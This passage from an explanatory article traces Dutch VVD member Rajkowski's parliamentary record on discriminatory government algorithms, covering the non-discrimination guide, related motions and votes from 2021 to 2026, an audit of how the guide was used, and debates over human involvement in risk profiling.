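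The project leader should bring together the technical experts, data analysts, lawyers and data protection officer, along with people who know the field and others with a stake in the system. In the municipality above, one of them might have known that shared addresses were more common among people with a migration background, and asked whether the criterion was worth using.

The guide does not list forbidden characteristics or set a maximum acceptable difference between groups. It is also voluntary, and a public body can skip or reorder some of the steps, for example if it buys a finished system.

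### The motion she signed

On 28 October 2021, during the budget debate on the Ministry of the Interior, Van Baarle tabled motion no. 39, asking the government to investigate, one year after distributing the guide, whether the relevant government services and local authorities knew about it and how far they were following its recommendations. The co-signatories included Rajkowski, Liane den Haan of her own one-member group, Sylvana Simons of the anti-racist party BIJ1 and Don Ceder of the Christian party ChristenUnie.

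This is the clearest evidence of Rajkowski's own position on discriminatory algorithms, but the motion was modest. It requested an investigation and gave public bodies no new duties.

The House adopted it on 2 November with the VVD's support. The PVV, JA21, Forum for Democracy (FVD) and the Van Haga group voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Begroting Binnenlandse Zaken 2022*. On the same day the VVD voted against two motions that went further. The House rejected one, Van Baarle's motion no. 33, on the algorithm checks that the coalition agreement would promise six weeks later. It adopted the other, Dassen's motion for a compulsory register.

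### What the follow-up found

The minister of the interior responded to motion no. 39 by saying the auditors would advise on how to spread the guide and increase its impact. They reported on 26 June 2023, two years after the guide went to the House. They had interviewed one or two employees at each of eight national bodies, including the tax authority, the benefits agency, the police and the student finance agency DUO. They did not interview any municipal employees, although the motion also covered local authorities.

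Several interviewees already knew the guide, while others read it only because the auditors were coming. None used it explicitly to develop algorithms, but several organisations had worked parts of it into their own rules. Auditdienst Rijk also found that the ministry had no plan for introducing the guide, had not clearly made anyone responsible for it and had not told users whom to contact with questions.

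The interviewees liked the practical examples but found the guide too long to go through for every algorithm. They weren't sure which algorithms it was meant for, or how it related to the IAMA and the other frameworks they had to deal with. Some also thought it wrongly left the hardest choices to developers, who they said should not have to make policy decisions such as whether a selection criterion is acceptable.

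The interviewees opposed making the guide compulsory, although the auditors expected that this would make it better known and more widely used. The interviewees feared the extra work and thought a new obligation could frustrate organisations that had already developed their own methods.

These views came from a few people at organisations the auditors had chosen with the ministry. The auditors did not test algorithms, and they warned that an organisation that ignores the guide may still be obeying the law. The House therefore learned something about how well the guide was known, but not whether it had prevented discrimination.

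### Her exchange with Van Baarle

In the committee debate of 22 March 2022, five months after they had signed the motion together, Van Baarle reminded Rajkowski that they had agreed on this subject during the budget debate. He asked her whether it would make sense to put some elements of the guide into law, so that organisations would always have to follow them when they process data.

Rajkowski called this "certainly interesting" and said people had also spoken of "ethics by design", which would cover other human rights. Citing the WRR's report on AI, she added that an algorithm can accidentally produce bad results along the way, even with every safeguard in place from the start. She said the people affected should therefore be able to report their experiences to its makers, who could then learn from them. She meant residents, not the police or the government departments that use the system.

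She ended by saying that the previous state secretary had promised to bring the guidelines to municipalities' attention and that a good deal was already in place, and she asked whether the matter wasn't as good as settled.

Van Baarle complimented her on her debating technique and agreed that the guide existed, but said it remained to be seen whether guidance would make a difference in practice. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already made privacy by design a legal duty, and he asked why preventing discrimination by design should not be one too. He said discriminatory algorithms had ruined people's lives, and asked whether she would work with DENK to change the law.

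Rajkowski replied that working together was always nice, but that she wanted to think about it and hear the state secretary's answer first. She gave three reasons for hesitating, according to the Tweede Kamer:

- The law already prohibits discrimination, so she was not sure what another legal provision would add.
- Someone would have to check compliance, and she did not know who that should be.
- Municipalities are responsible for their own algorithms but don't have enough experts.

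She said she understood his appeal but wanted to consider it in its wider context, and that the subject was too broad for her to give a conclusive answer yet.

Her doubt about what a new law would add can be answered fairly well. A ban on discrimination is usually enforced only after someone complains or a regulator starts an investigation. If public bodies had a duty to take precautions, a regulator could ask one for evidence that it has taken them before anyone was harmed. The privacy rule Van Baarle mentioned has the same advantage.

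Rajkowski's question about who would do the checking is harder to answer, and Van Baarle did not name a supervisor in the exchange. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) can enforce privacy by design, but discrimination by an algorithm is not always a data protection matter. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights can give a non-binding opinion on whether someone has discriminated.

The auditors' 2023 findings partly support Van Baarle's distrust of guidance, since nobody they interviewed was explicitly using the guide. The findings also show why making all 69 pages law would have been a bad idea. But Van Baarle had asked for only some of the steps, and an organisation with its own method could probably have met a short list of legal requirements without giving up that method.

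The feedback Rajkowski discussed would have helped with problems that a design team can't foresee, such as a criterion that starts to affect one group more as the population changes. Such feedback depends on people knowing that an algorithm played a part in what happened to them, which she did not go into.

### The motions she did not sign

On 29 March 2022, a week after the exchange, the members held the two-minute debate. Rajkowski tabled one motion, with Van Weerdenburg, on equipment from hostile countries in vital infrastructure. In motion no. 829, Van Baarle and colleagues asked the government to promote the guide among private organisations that might process data related to people's origin. Kathmann and Leijten signed it, but Rajkowski did not.

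The main argument that day was about motion no. 833, a much stronger measure. In it, Leijten and four others asked the government to stop all risk profiling without a specific suspicion until it had cleaned up its contaminated data and carried out the human rights test. Ministries were already searching their systems for discriminatory algorithms, and Leijten argued that they should stop using risk profiles in the meantime as a precaution.

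Van Huffelen advised against the motion. She said the tax authority had stopped using such profiles, but that a general stop would disrupt too much of the government's work. She could not rule out that other bodies were still using unlawful profiles, though she said a human should always intervene after a profile had selected someone. Leijten suggested changing the principle from "yes, provided" to "no, unless", and Kathmann offered this as a way out, but Van Huffelen found it too vague. The Tweede Kamer's *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* shows that Rajkowski did not join the discussion.

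Three months later, on 30 June 2022, Van Baarle put his idea for a law into motion no. 877. He, Leijten, Bouchallikh and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals asked for a bill as soon as possible that would oblige the government and companies to use concrete safeguards against discrimination by algorithms, both when developing and when introducing them.

Rajkowski's name is missing from this motion too. Van Baarle had invited her to work with him on exactly this, so her absence means a little more than it would on a subject she had never discussed, but it doesn't prove that she opposed a law. The motion also covered companies, and she may have objected to that part or wanted to wait for the AI Act.

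### Her party's votes and the human involvement rule

The VVD's support for a general ban goes back to April 2021, about a month after Rajkowski entered the House. During an all-night debate on the cabinet's minutes about the childcare benefits scandal, Klaver and the PvdA leader Lilianne Ploumen proposed a motion calling on the government to stop using discriminatory algorithms as soon as possible. Computable reported that only the PVV, FVD and JA21 voted against it, so the VVD was in favour. Supporting the motion in principle was easier than telling which algorithms discriminate, especially when the criteria look neutral.

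By February 2025, when the House voted on the subject again, the argument had moved to Article 22 of the GDPR. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply, for example where a law allows such decisions and protects people's rights.

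How this applies to risk profiling is not obvious, because a profile often only selects someone for a check. The government believed it did not need a specific law for profiling, as long as any consequences came only after "meaningful" human involvement. Involvement would be meaningful if, for example, an official looked at the file again and was free to disregard the score, but not if the official approved whatever the system suggested.

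The AP set more conditions, according to a motion by Six Dijkstra in the debate of 20 February 2025. A public body had to regularly check whether its selection discriminated and address that risk, make the selection sufficiently known to the people concerned, and ensure it did not automatically have other serious consequences for them.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice complicated matters further with its ruling in the SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Doğukan Ergin of DENK asked whether the government's view still held after the ruling, and complained that a promised analysis was late. State Secretary Teun Struycken told him the analysis would come shortly after the recess.

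Human involvement is a weak safeguard on its own, since officials had also examined the childcare benefits model's selections by hand.

Three of the motions from that debate concerned people's protection against such systems, and the Tweede Kamer printed their texts in full:

- No. 1287, by Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, asked the government always to tell people when a partly or fully automated risk selection had led to a decision about them, and to explain in its letters how they could object or complain.
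- No. 1288, by Ergin, asked for a list of all algorithms whose selections had consequences for people without meaningful human involvement.
- No. 1289, also by Ergin, asked the government to investigate how far private organisations were following the steps in the non-discrimination guide.

State Secretary Zsolt Szabó left the first to the judgement of the House and advised against the other two. He said the algorithm register would provide the information Ergin wanted. Ergin replied that the register contained only 4 percent of algorithms, and that a simple list required much less detail. On private organisations, Szabó pointed to the AI Act's safeguards against discrimination in high-risk systems.

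On 4 March, the House adopted no. 1287 unanimously and rejected the other two, with the VVD voting against both, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025). The motion that passed would help with the feedback Rajkowski had asked for in 2022. No. 1289 was very similar to the motion she had signed in 2021, except that it concerned private organisations. She had moved to another portfolio by the time of the vote.

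### As spokesperson on racism

Rajkowski returned to the subject of discrimination when racism became part of her portfolio in July 2024. The Tweede Kamer (2025) lists her as present at the committee debate on discrimination, racism and human rights on 11 September 2025. Buijsse replaced her at the two-minute debate on 2 October and tabled motion no. 496 on behalf of them both.

That motion, which was about social media, called for the government to urge the European Commission to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and to fine companies that kept refusing to share data about their algorithms with researchers. It also mentioned an earlier motion by Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz calling for a European ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms. Both motions concerned what platforms show their users rather than whom the government selects for checks.

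Another motion from the same debate, which Rajkowski did not sign, more directly addressed the problem of neutral criteria. Michiel van Nispen of the SP and Mikal Tseggai of GroenLinks-PvdA asked the government to encourage public bodies to use data from Statistics Netherlands to find out whether their decisions disadvantaged particular groups. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, Van Nispen explained that this sometimes requires sensitive personal data. In March 2022, Van Weerdenburg had warned that removing such data would make discrimination impossible to detect. In the municipality example, nobody could calculate the difference between the two groups without knowing who belonged to each. But the municipality can use that information to test a profile without using it to select people.

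When the House returned to the subject after a committee debate on 21 May 2026, Rajkowski was on leave and Verkuijlen spoke for the VVD. A state commission on discrimination and racism had advised the government to stop its current data-driven profiling until it could guarantee that the systems were fair and respected human rights. Sandra Beckerman of the SP asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations on profiling. Van Baarle wanted to make two discrimination tests compulsory for the whole public sector.

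Verkuijlen signed a milder motion by Mpanzu Bamenga of D66, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* for that debate. In it, they accepted that the discrimination test would remain voluntary for the time being, and asked the government to aim to have as many public bodies as possible use it. Van Baarle signed that one too.
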